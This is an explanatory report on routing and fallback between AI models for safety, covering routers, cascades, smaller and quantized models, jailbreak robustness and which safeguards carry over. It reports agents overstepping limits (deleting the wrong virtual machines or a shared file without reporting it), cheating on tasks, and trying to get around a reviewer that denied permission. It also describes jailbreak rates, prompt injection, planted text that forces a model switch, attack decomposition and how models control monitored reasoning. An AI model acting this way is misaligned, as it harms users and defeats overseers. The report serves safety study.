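The router is slightly better than the honest baseline on average, and the median difference is zero. It appears to fail against the hindsight baseline, which reached zero because, with all 44 models available, at least one happened to give no harmful answers in each group of test categories. That zero is the "false floor" in the paper's title.

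Most of that small gain came from picking one model for all requests, not from matching requests to models. The researchers used training to set how much the router relied on its prediction for the individual request and how much on each model's average. Training nearly always led it to rely on the average, so it sent every request to the same model. Picking one fixed model by its average predicted risk accounted for 98% of the gain with two models available, and all of it with more.

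A short identity explains why such a router can gain so little over a fixed model:

H_router − H_fixed = d × (h_router − h_fixed)

The left side is the router's excess harm, which is its overall harm rate minus the fixed model's. On the right, *d* is the deferral rate, the share of requests that the router sends to some other model, and the lower-case rates cover only those requests. If the router never defers, its excess harm is zero. Suppose instead that it defers on 20% of requests, and that its choices cause harm on 15% of these, while the fixed model would have caused harm on 10%. Its excess harm is then 0.20 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

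The router did much better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training data. On these familiar categories, the gap between the two baselines was only 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points on unfamiliar ones. The router also beat the hindsight baseline there, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Safety routing could therefore benefit a service whose users keep making familiar kinds of request, but operators mostly want a safety router for requests unlike those they planned for.

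The router's predictions weakened in the same way. Bhatti and Vaddina measured them with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case as riskier than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell from 0.86 on familiar categories to 0.65 on new ones. A router that followed its prediction on every request would have needed an AUROC of about 0.68 to match the honest baseline with 44 models, and 0.79 with two.

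Routing could reduce harm even less on AgentDojo, where a perfect router that chose a model before the agent started work would have cut it by at most two percentage points. The best model already failed in only 0.2% of scenarios, which left little room for improvement. Such a router also has to choose from the user's request alone, before the malicious instructions arrive. Defences around the model reduced harm more. On one family of attacks, the strongest defence cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 48% to 7%.

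Of seven safety collections, three met the researchers' preregistered test, and only HELM showed a large effect from shift. The size of the effect also depends on who judges the answers. With all 44 models, the gap between the baselines on unfamiliar categories was 11.3 points when either judge's verdict counted but 1.2 points under the GPT judge alone. AgentDojo can't be used to test what happens when several models have different weaknesses, which is where routing should help most. The researchers call this the main gap in their evidence. Their case against the hindsight baseline doesn't depend on these numbers, since no operator can choose a model using test results that don't exist yet.

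SCRouter's results are inconclusive. Its scale runs from random choice, at zero, to perfect choice, and always using one model chosen in advance could also score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues took their unfamiliar requests from new datasets, but these covered the same nine kinds of security problem as the training data. Bhatti and Vaddina ran a harder test by withholding whole categories from training.

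Bhatti and Vaddina also tested 96 cascades. Sixteen caused less harm than the best fixed options at the same planned budget, by at most half a percentage point. Thirteen of these were also as useful, and in 12 of the 13 the saving came from the cheap model rather than from escalation.

In one simulation, a system handed each task to a fallback model unless the primary model said it had noticed malicious instructions. Some primary models never reported any, so the fallback handled 94% to 98% of the tasks, and its weaknesses largely determined how much harm the system did. An operator who had tested only the primary model would have missed this. Attackers can also manipulate routing decisions.

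### Can small models recognise when to hand a request on?

Some systems let a small model decide whether to pass a request on. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, tested this with models that select one option from a list instead of writing text. The four models in the main test, each with about 4 billion parameters, chose among 15 regular categories and a fallback option called "Other". The researchers gave each model the same input twice, once with the correct category on the regular list and once with that category moved into "Other".

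Models often failed to choose the fallback option, "Other", even when they could recognise a question's category. The researchers tested one model, Intern, on questions it had classified correctly in a separate task. It chose the right option 97.9% of the time when the category was listed, but only 23.1% of the time when the right answer was "Other". Another model, Kev, was much more reliable and chose the fallback correctly in 74% to 98% of cases across three datasets.

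The wording of the rule also mattered. Across all 500 questions in that dataset, Intern chose "Other" correctly 59% of the time when the instructions listed what it covered, but only 23% of the time when they said it covered everything outside the regular categories, which meant the same thing. Larger models were not always more consistent. The smallest version of Intern, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave almost equal results with the two wordings, but only because it hardly ever chose "Other".

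Most of these tests concern sorting requests into categories. A smaller experiment comes closer to a cascade. The researchers gave the models quality estimates for a fast answer and a slow one, along with the extra cost of the slow answer. The correct rule was to defer to the slow model if

q_slow − λ × c > q_fast

where the *q* terms are the two quality estimates, *c* is the extra cost and *λ* is how much cost matters. They then changed only *λ*, so that the correct choice switched. None of the four models got both choices right for even one question, and two of them always chose the fast answer. Errors also went the other way. In a case where the slow answer was no better, Intern needlessly deferred on 32 of 64 inputs under one wording of the rule and on none under the other. During an overload, needless deferrals would add to the strong model's queue.

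When the researchers did the arithmetic in advance and gave the models the results, two of the four made every choice correctly. An operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary software compare the numbers, as FrugalGPT's threshold does. The researchers tried a similar approach on the sorting task, where Intern only named the category and a fixed rule chose the option. The share of questions it got right in both versions rose from 21% to 66%. The remaining mistakes came from naming the wrong category, which a fixed rule can't correct.

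## Are smaller models less safe than the models they replace?

A small model may be less useful for a cyberattack than the large model it replaces, but easier to persuade to help. An operator therefore needs to assess separately how much harm a fallback model could enable, how reliably it refuses harmful requests, how often it makes mistakes or invents facts, and how it behaves as an agent with tools.

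In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the smaller models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the largest one, but they make more factual errors and are more likely to overwrite a user's work. Small open models, which anyone can download, can be far less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

### How much harm a model could enable

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below the top of its scale. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI had never before given this rating to the smaller, faster models in a family. A service that falls back from Sol to Luna therefore stays in the same risk category.

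Luna is still weaker than Sol at hacking. OpenAI tested the versions it released in August on simulated attacks against computer networks, where a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios and Luna passed 8 of 13, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that update.

Size made less difference on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge that could matter for a biological weapon. Terra had the highest score in July, and Luna scored higher than Sol in August. Refusals count as correct answers, though, so a model can also score higher by refusing more often.

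The danger of a harmful request depends on two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(its help is good enough)

Suppose a primary model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a weaker fallback complies with 12%. For a hard task, such as breaking into a well-defended network, the primary's help might be good enough 80% of the time and the fallback's 10%. The chance that a harmful request leads to harm is then 1.6% with the primary and 1.2% with the fallback. For an easy task, such as writing a scam email, both models' help might be good enough 90% of the time. The chance is then 1.8% with the primary and 10.8% with the fallback, or six times as high.

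Switching to a weaker model therefore helps most with requests that only a strong model can fulfil. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity. Its safeguards on Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and they also catch some harmless requests. Users can retry prompts on a less capable model.

### Refusals within one family

OpenAI tests refusals with difficult conversations modelled on real ones. It switches off classifiers and other outside safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure the model alone. It also chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so failures are much more common in the tests than in ordinary use. The table shows the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's content rules.

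| Test | Sol, July | Terra, July | Luna, July | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Gore | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Self-harm, standard test | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
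| Mental health, long conversations | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 97.7% |

The August versions are different models, and OpenAI ran their safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, so a fair comparison uses models from the same month. Luna scored higher than Sol in six of the eight categories of disallowed content in July and in four in August.

Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. The extremism scores are consistent with a test of 53 conversations. If that was the size, Sol failed two in July and Luna failed one. Gore was the only category in which both smaller models did much worse than Sol, but in August Luna did better than Sol on gore.

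For the long conversations, OpenAI simulates adversarial users and checks every message the model sends. In July, 14.4% of Sol's messages in the self-harm conversations broke the rules, compared with 9.5% of Luna's and 5.3% of Terra's. By this measure, a user in distress would have been safer after being switched from Sol to Terra.

OpenAI tested the smaller models less thoroughly. To forecast how a new model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write its own version of the last answer, and counts the violations. For example, it estimated that about 8.6 per 100,000 of Sol's answers would break OpenAI's harassment policy. The July card doesn't include this forecast for Terra or Luna, so an operator can compare the three models only on unusually hard cases.

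### Refusals under attack

A model that refuses a plain harmful request may still comply with a jailbreak. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 models on 400 plain harmful requests, then on the same requests reworded with published jailbreak prompts. An automated judge counted an answer as unsafe if it complied with the request.

| Model | Parameters | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, reworded requests |
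|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |

Pal measured the effect of rewording on the odds of an unsafe answer, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a model that gives unsafe answers at rate *p*. The measure is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

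s = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

Here *p₁* is the rate for plain requests and *p₂* the rate for reworded ones. The value of *s* was between 1.7 and 2.9 for all 12 models, so rewording multiplied the odds by roughly 6 to 18. Small models were only slightly more sensitive to rewording on this scale, and that difference could come from the judge's mistakes. But they started from higher odds, so they did far worse on reworded requests. The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models was 10 percentage points on plain requests and 58 on reworded ones. An operator who tested only plain requests would rank the models almost correctly but greatly underestimate how much a switch could reduce safety.

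The judge was also less reliable for small models, partly because they often gave muddled replies. About 31% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to reworded requests were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance. Even if the judge wrongly counted all of these as unsafe, correcting for that would still leave an unsafe rate of 39.7%, compared with 11.2% for the largest Qwen model after the same correction.

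The models differed in more than size. Pal ran those below 8 billion parameters in compressed form on a free cloud machine and used most of the larger ones through hosted services. The settings that control how a model picks its next word also varied, and the large Llama model comes from a different release than the small ones.

Phi-3.5-mini did much better than other models of its size. Pal compared the models' internal activity when refusing and when complying, using Cohen's *d*, the distance between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Rewording reduced *d* from 6.8 to 4.0 for Phi, so the two states stayed far apart. For the smallest Qwen model, *d* fell from 1.6 to 0.4, so the states mostly overlapped. This fits the difference in refusals, but a comparison of two models of such different sizes can't establish the cause.

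A fallback model can also handle one kind of harmful request much less safely than another. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 76% of reworded requests about fraud but only 25% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a test limited to weapons would have missed its worst results.

Other studies reach different conclusions about the effect of size. Pal cites HarmBench, a benchmark that found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another study Pal cites, an automated attack succeeded about 33% of the time on a DeepSeek-based model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55% on one with 32 billion. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that smaller models often refused more than larger ones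 from the same developer.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of attack. Pal used fixed, published prompts, while some of the others used attacks optimised by a program. The developer's training matters too. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests in August, both Sol and Luna did about as well as recent predecessors. Pal's figures for tiny open models are therefore a poor estimate of how well a commercial fallback like Luna resists attacks, but they are a good reason to test any small open model before adding it to a fallback chain.

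### Errors and invented facts

In OpenAI's July tests, larger GPT-5.6 models tended to make fewer factual errors than smaller ones. In August, OpenAI compared the new versions with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, both Sol and Luna cut the rate of factual errors by about 60% or more. On fact-heavy conversations and on conversations that users had flagged for errors, Sol again cut errors by about 60%, but Luna cut them by about 30%.

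If GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's previous everyday model, made 100 errors on one of these other sets, Sol would make about 40 and Luna about 70. Someone moved from Sol to Luna would then see about 1.75 times as many errors, but still fewer than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

The difference can grow on specialist questions. HealthBench Professional tests how well and how safely a model helps clinicians, with scores adjusted for answer length. In July, Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7. In August, Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1, doubling the gap between them to about 10 points. The August versions replaced a model built for quick answers. Luna may lose more than Sol when it has little time to reason, but the models had also changed since July.

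A model's errors do less harm if it admits when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a "hallucination rate", the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, a model of the same generation.

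The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

W = (1 − a) × g

where *a* is the share the model answers correctly and *g* is its hallucination rate. Suppose a strong model answers 70% correctly and guesses on half of the rest, while a weaker one answers 50% correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest. The strong model gives wrong answers to 15% of questions and the weaker one to 5%. The weaker model is less useful, but it misleads people less often. An operator who compared only accuracy would miss this.

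### Behaviour as an agent

An agent can do damage even when nobody asks it for anything harmful. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to finish a coding task without overwriting changes that the test had added to the user's files. OpenAI reports that Sol preserved the changes 83% of the time, Terra 81% and Luna 73%. Sol preserved them and also completed the task correctly in 44% of cases, Terra in 37% and Luna in 32%.

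The smaller models did as well as Sol at asking users to confirm financial transactions, with all three scoring at least 98%. Luna's weakness in the file test therefore seems to be keeping track of a complicated task, so requiring it to ask before certain actions might not prevent the damage.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Terra resisted 94.6% of attacks made through search results and software tools, Sol 91.0% and Luna 89.7%. All three resisted almost every attack in an easier test that used connections to other apps. The August card repeats the easier test but omits Luna from the table, although its text describes Luna as equal to earlier models.

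A more capable agent can also be riskier because it is more persistent. OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding work with GPT-5.5 and Sol, and looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol took such actions more often, though still rarely. In one case from internal use, it could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others, and unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI thinks Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning settings partly explains such actions. It didn't report simulation results for Terra or Luna, so it is unclear whether a smaller model would give up sooner and do less damage. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a similar simulation.

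Monitors often look for misbehaviour in an agent's written reasoning, so they work better if the model can't easily control what it writes there. OpenAI tested this by asking models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Sol succeeded more often than earlier models. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, it followed the rules in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that Terra's ability was as low as that of earlier models, which favours the smaller model. OpenAI did not run the test on Luna.

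Results from outside the companies are less detailed but cover more developers. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

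InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, so a switch from Fable to Opus would leave the risk of cheating about the same. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, but Flash also belongs to an older generation, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

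### A smaller model or an older one?

Operators often have to choose between a small model from the current generation and a large one from the previous generation. ChatGPT's Pro plan, for example, falls back to an older model. The July card makes it possible to compare GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, long conversations | 82.0% | 98.9% |
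| Self-harm, long conversations | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 58.5% |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 55.7 |
| Avoids overwriting a user's changes | 88% | 73% |

Luna does better in most of these tests, and much better in conversations about mental health. GPT-5.5 is the safer choice for an agent that edits files, but it is also better at hacking. It beat Luna on OpenAI's hacking puzzles and passed 12 of 13 scenarios in the simulated network attacks, a higher share than Sol. An older flagship may therefore be a poor choice if the switch is meant to limit help with an attack.

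An older model may also depend on instructions that the newer one no longer needs. OpenAI says it gave earlier models extra prompts to stop them overwriting users' work, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without such prompts. If a service falls back from GPT-5.6 to GPT-5.5 and keeps the system prompt written for GPT-5.6, the older model could run without the instructions it needs.

Pal's results also don't separate the effects of size and age. Mixtral-8x7B, the oldest model in the study, has 47 billion parameters in total and uses about 13 billion for each token. It gave unsafe answers to 41% of reworded requests, far more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did. Its age and its design could both be responsible.

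### The same model at lower precision

A model can become weaker without becoming smaller or older. Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually makes the model cheaper to run. In a simple version, the software divides a weight *w* by a step size *s*, rounds the result to a whole number *q*, and multiplies by *s* again when it needs the weight:

q = round(w / s), ŵ = s × q

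With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 is stored as 5 and used as 0.5. The error is at most half a step if the weight is within the range the stored numbers can cover. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the steps have to be coarse, but the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model shrink from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 35 at four.

Each rounding error is small, but a model combines billions of weights, and together the errors can change which word comes next. When a model is about as likely to refuse a request as to comply, these errors could change whether it refuses.

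Quantization usually seems to have only a mild effect on refusals. *Towards understanding and improving refusal in compressed models via mechanistic interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared quantization with pruning, which removes weights. According to Pal's summary of the results, quantization usually kept refusals closer to the original model's than pruning did, and four-bit versions changed only slightly. Quantization therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap between Pal's small and large models. But Pal didn't run any model at both precisions, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap came from compression.

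Individual answers can change even when the average effect is mild. Suppose that, out of every 100 harmful requests, a quantized model answers three that the original refused and refuses three that the original answered. Its refusal rate is the same, but three harmful requests that used to fail now work. An operator would find these changes only by comparing the two models' answers to each request. This matters even to operators who have no fallback model, since changing hosts can also change the model's numerical precision.

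## Do safeguards carry over to the fallback model?

Only some safeguards carry over. The fallback model has its own training, but account rules and tool permissions usually stay in place. The system prompt also stays, but it may work less well on a model it wasn't written for. Classifiers often change because Anthropic and OpenAI fit their checks to each model. They give less capable models lighter checks, on the reasoning that weaker models can do less damage. That reasoning holds for misuse that takes great skill, such as developing a biological weapon, but not for harm caused by a model's own mistakes.

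### What happens to each layer

A fallback model that lacks the primary model's robustness training can be much easier to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The comparison exaggerates the difference because OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, but a user who moved from Astra to Sol would still lose the newer model's robustness training.

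Developers often write system prompts to correct the habits of one model. OpenAI publishes sample prompts based on behaviour it observed in Astra, and it advises developers to evaluate them on the model they choose. Astra, for example, tends to stop and ask the user a question when the answer could change the result. A developer who finds this annoying might tell it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on. If the service then falls back to a model that already asks too rarely, that model would get the same instruction and could act on a bad guess.

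Some safety rules depend on both the prompt and the model's training. The system message contains OpenAI's rules for when a model must ask for confirmation, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow them. A fallback model can receive the same rules without having had that training.

How well a classifier carries over to another model depends on its input. A classifier that reads the text of a conversation can work with any model. An activation classifier reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each one. In the GPT-5.6 family, it trained them for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, the smallest model.

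A switch from Sol to Luna removes one layer of checking but keeps the others. On all three models, a fast classifier looks for messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model then checks whether the response breaks OpenAI's policy.

Account records normally follow the user between one company's models, but their effect can depend on the model. OpenAI trained Astra to have a stricter mode, which OpenAI can turn on for high-risk accounts. In this mode, Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. If a high-risk account moves to a model without that training, it keeps its risk label, but OpenAI has no stricter mode to turn on. If a gateway sends the request to another company, that company may know nothing about the account's history.

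Special permissions may not carry over either. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for defensive security work covers only a particular person or service, organisation, model and product. Anthropic's similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, covers Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 but not the newer Opus 5.5, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A verified security researcher may therefore face fewer restrictions on the fallback model than on the primary.

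Operators can also design safeguards that keep working after a switch to another model. OpenAI gives ChatGPT safety summaries, which carry information about earlier signs of risk into later conversations, and has tested them on several models. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default, the summaries improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. Any model can read a summary, but how well it responds depends on its training.

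Tool permissions carry over most easily because software outside the model enforces them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that by default blocks network access and lets the agent edit files only in the current workspace. These limits stay the same when the model changes, but an operator may have chosen them with a more careful model in mind. The sandbox lets an agent overwrite anything in the workspace, and Luna was more likely than Sol to overwrite a user's changes.

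### How Anthropic hands over flagged requests

Anthropic checks every request to its newest models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about Opus 5, describes two stages. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output. If the second model also flags the request, Anthropic's system either refuses it or runs it again on a less capable Claude model, which has its own checks and may refuse too.

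In Claude's apps this switch is on by default. Users can turn it off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API have to opt in.

Which less capable model answers a flagged request depends on the subject, and the rules have changed several times. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The table combines the rules for those models with the ones in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

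| Model the user chose | Flagged cybersecurity | Flagged biology | Flagged work on frontier AI models | Attempts to extract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | No recommended fallback in the API |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked |

The cybersecurity rules cover offensive work, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Users can still ask Opus 5.5 to write secure code or scan source code for flaws. The biology rules cover dual-use areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

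Some categories are not about public safety. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict help with building competing AI models, and requests to extract a model's reasoning are often attempts at distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. It makes sense to block extraction requests outright, because a weaker model can't supply the original model's reasoning.

Anthropic's checks also cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. A user can therefore trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious, for example by asking for a summary of a web page that contains exploit code. Someone other than the user could plant such text to move the user to the fallback model, though this would help an attacker only if the fallback were easier to manipulate.

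### How OpenAI's approach has changed

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity, and routed some high-risk requests to a less capable model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.2. If a user was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all their requests, including those unrelated to cybersecurity, until the user gained trusted access or the restriction ended.

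With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users decide whether to switch models when a request needs an extra safety check. Codex warns that the answer may take longer, and the user can wait or retry the request on Luna, which skips this check but keeps OpenAI's other safeguards. OpenAI says this control won't switch models without telling the user. It later extended the checks to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

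OpenAI relies more on the primary model's own behaviour with GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Astra has its own activation classifiers and the stricter mode for high-risk accounts. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same sets of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity in its API, it returns errors and temporarily restricts access rather than switching to a fallback model. A restriction can last seven days. If a business doesn't tell OpenAI which end user sent each request, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's activity.

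Anthropic picks a weaker model that it considers less dangerous on the subject of the request. OpenAI offers its weaker model, Luna, mainly as a way to avoid a delay, although Luna is in the same High risk category as Sol.

### The argument for matching safeguards to capability

Checks slow answers down and sometimes stop legitimate work, so one argument is that a developer should use strict ones only where a model's help could do serious harm.

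A simple calculation shows why the same request might deserve a refusal from one model and an answer from another. Let *p* be the probability that the person asking is malicious, *B* the benefit of an answer to a legitimate user, and *L* the expected harm of answering a malicious one. Refusing is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p > B / (B + L)

Suppose a strong model's answer is worth 1 unit to a legitimate user but does 999 units of harm if the user is malicious. The model should refuse once the chance of malice exceeds 0.1%. If a weaker model's answer is worth the same but does only 19 units of harm, the threshold is 5%. The strong model should therefore refuse a request that has a 1% chance of being malicious, while the weaker model should answer it. The weaker model's answer is probably also less useful, but if it were worth 0.8 units, the threshold would still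 be about 4%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes this case for biology. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Opus 5 answers instead because it can't help such a user as much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same argument at Fable 5's launch, when the fallback was Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's announcement refers to the company's own capability assessments but gives no figures for the difference between the models, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much danger the switch removes.

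The argument depends on how capable a model is in absolute terms, and on the subject. Anthropic considers Opus 5 weak enough in biology to take over Fable's flagged requests, but strong enough at hacking that its own flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 was better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's. A model doesn't become safe because a stronger one comes out, so a service that always fell back to the previous flagship would eventually fall back to a dangerous model.

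OpenAI's retry button is harder to justify this way. OpenAI rates Luna High, which means it considers the model capable enough to need strong safeguards, and the button sends Luna the requests that looked risky enough for another check. Luna is worse at hacking than Sol, which is a reason for lighter checks, but whether that makes up for the missing layer depends on the task. OpenAI's overall ratings are too broad to show which tasks are safe to send without it.

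The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested models together with their safeguards, which is closer to what a user would experience. Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. Sol did better on harmless requests, allowing 99% to Astra's 95.3%. A service that fell back from Astra to Sol would therefore let through about twice as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, 34% instead of 17%. This fits the idea that a less capable model can be more permissive, but it doesn't prove that the extra answers are harmless. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that such answers vary in risk.

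The argument can also fail against a patient attacker, who could split a complex attack into many small requests that each look low-risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card calls this "mosaic decomposition" and lists it as an understudied risk. A weaker model that could never plan the whole attack might still handle most of the pieces. But OpenAI expects serious cyberattacks to take dozens or hundreds of steps, so frequent blocks and account bans could still make such attacks slow and expensive.

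A weaker fallback helps only with requests that the classifier catches, because the ones it misses still go to the primary model. In OpenAI's July tests on difficult cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

### Harms that don't require a capable model

The harm from a bad answer, *L*, is in many cases the same for both models or larger for the weaker one. A scammer, for example, doesn't need a frontier model to write a scam email. The calculation above supports lighter checks on the weaker model because it uses a smaller *L* for that model, so it doesn't justify lighter checks in these cases.

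A weaker model is more likely to get medical questions wrong, so its advice can do more harm. A classifier that looks for misuse won't catch this, because the user has no bad intentions. Anthropic's biology safeguards caused some of the switches to a weaker model. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions to guard against biological weapons. This included some questions from people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results, which a less capable Opus model answered instead. Opus may have answered most of them well. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August.

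Responding well to someone in crisis also depends on the model's skill. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional help. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), this led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The company made these improvements to ChatGPT's default model, so a fallback without similar training wouldn't have them. Lower capability is no reason to send a suicidal user to a weaker model, and OpenAI has instead tested routing emotional messages to a reasoning model.

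AI agents can also do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI tested whether its models would try to get around an automated reviewer that had denied them permission to do something. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. GPT-6 Astra never did. In most of the failures, the model retried much the same command, but the results show that an older, less capable model can need closer supervision than its successor.

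OpenAI's monitoring may not follow that pattern. With Astra, it introduced a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, and that can pause the conversation. OpenAI describes this safeguard as new for Astra. The safeguards of GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from the GPT-5.6 card, which OpenAI published two months before it introduced the monitor. If the monitor doesn't cover those models, a coding agent that falls back from Astra to a cheaper model would lose supervision that is unrelated to its hacking ability.

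### What false positives cost

Most people whose requests a classifier flags may have no harmful intent. One reason is that malicious requests are rare. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = r × m / (r × m + f × (1 − m))

where *m* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Its precision is about 8%, so roughly 11 in every 12 flagged requests are harmless.

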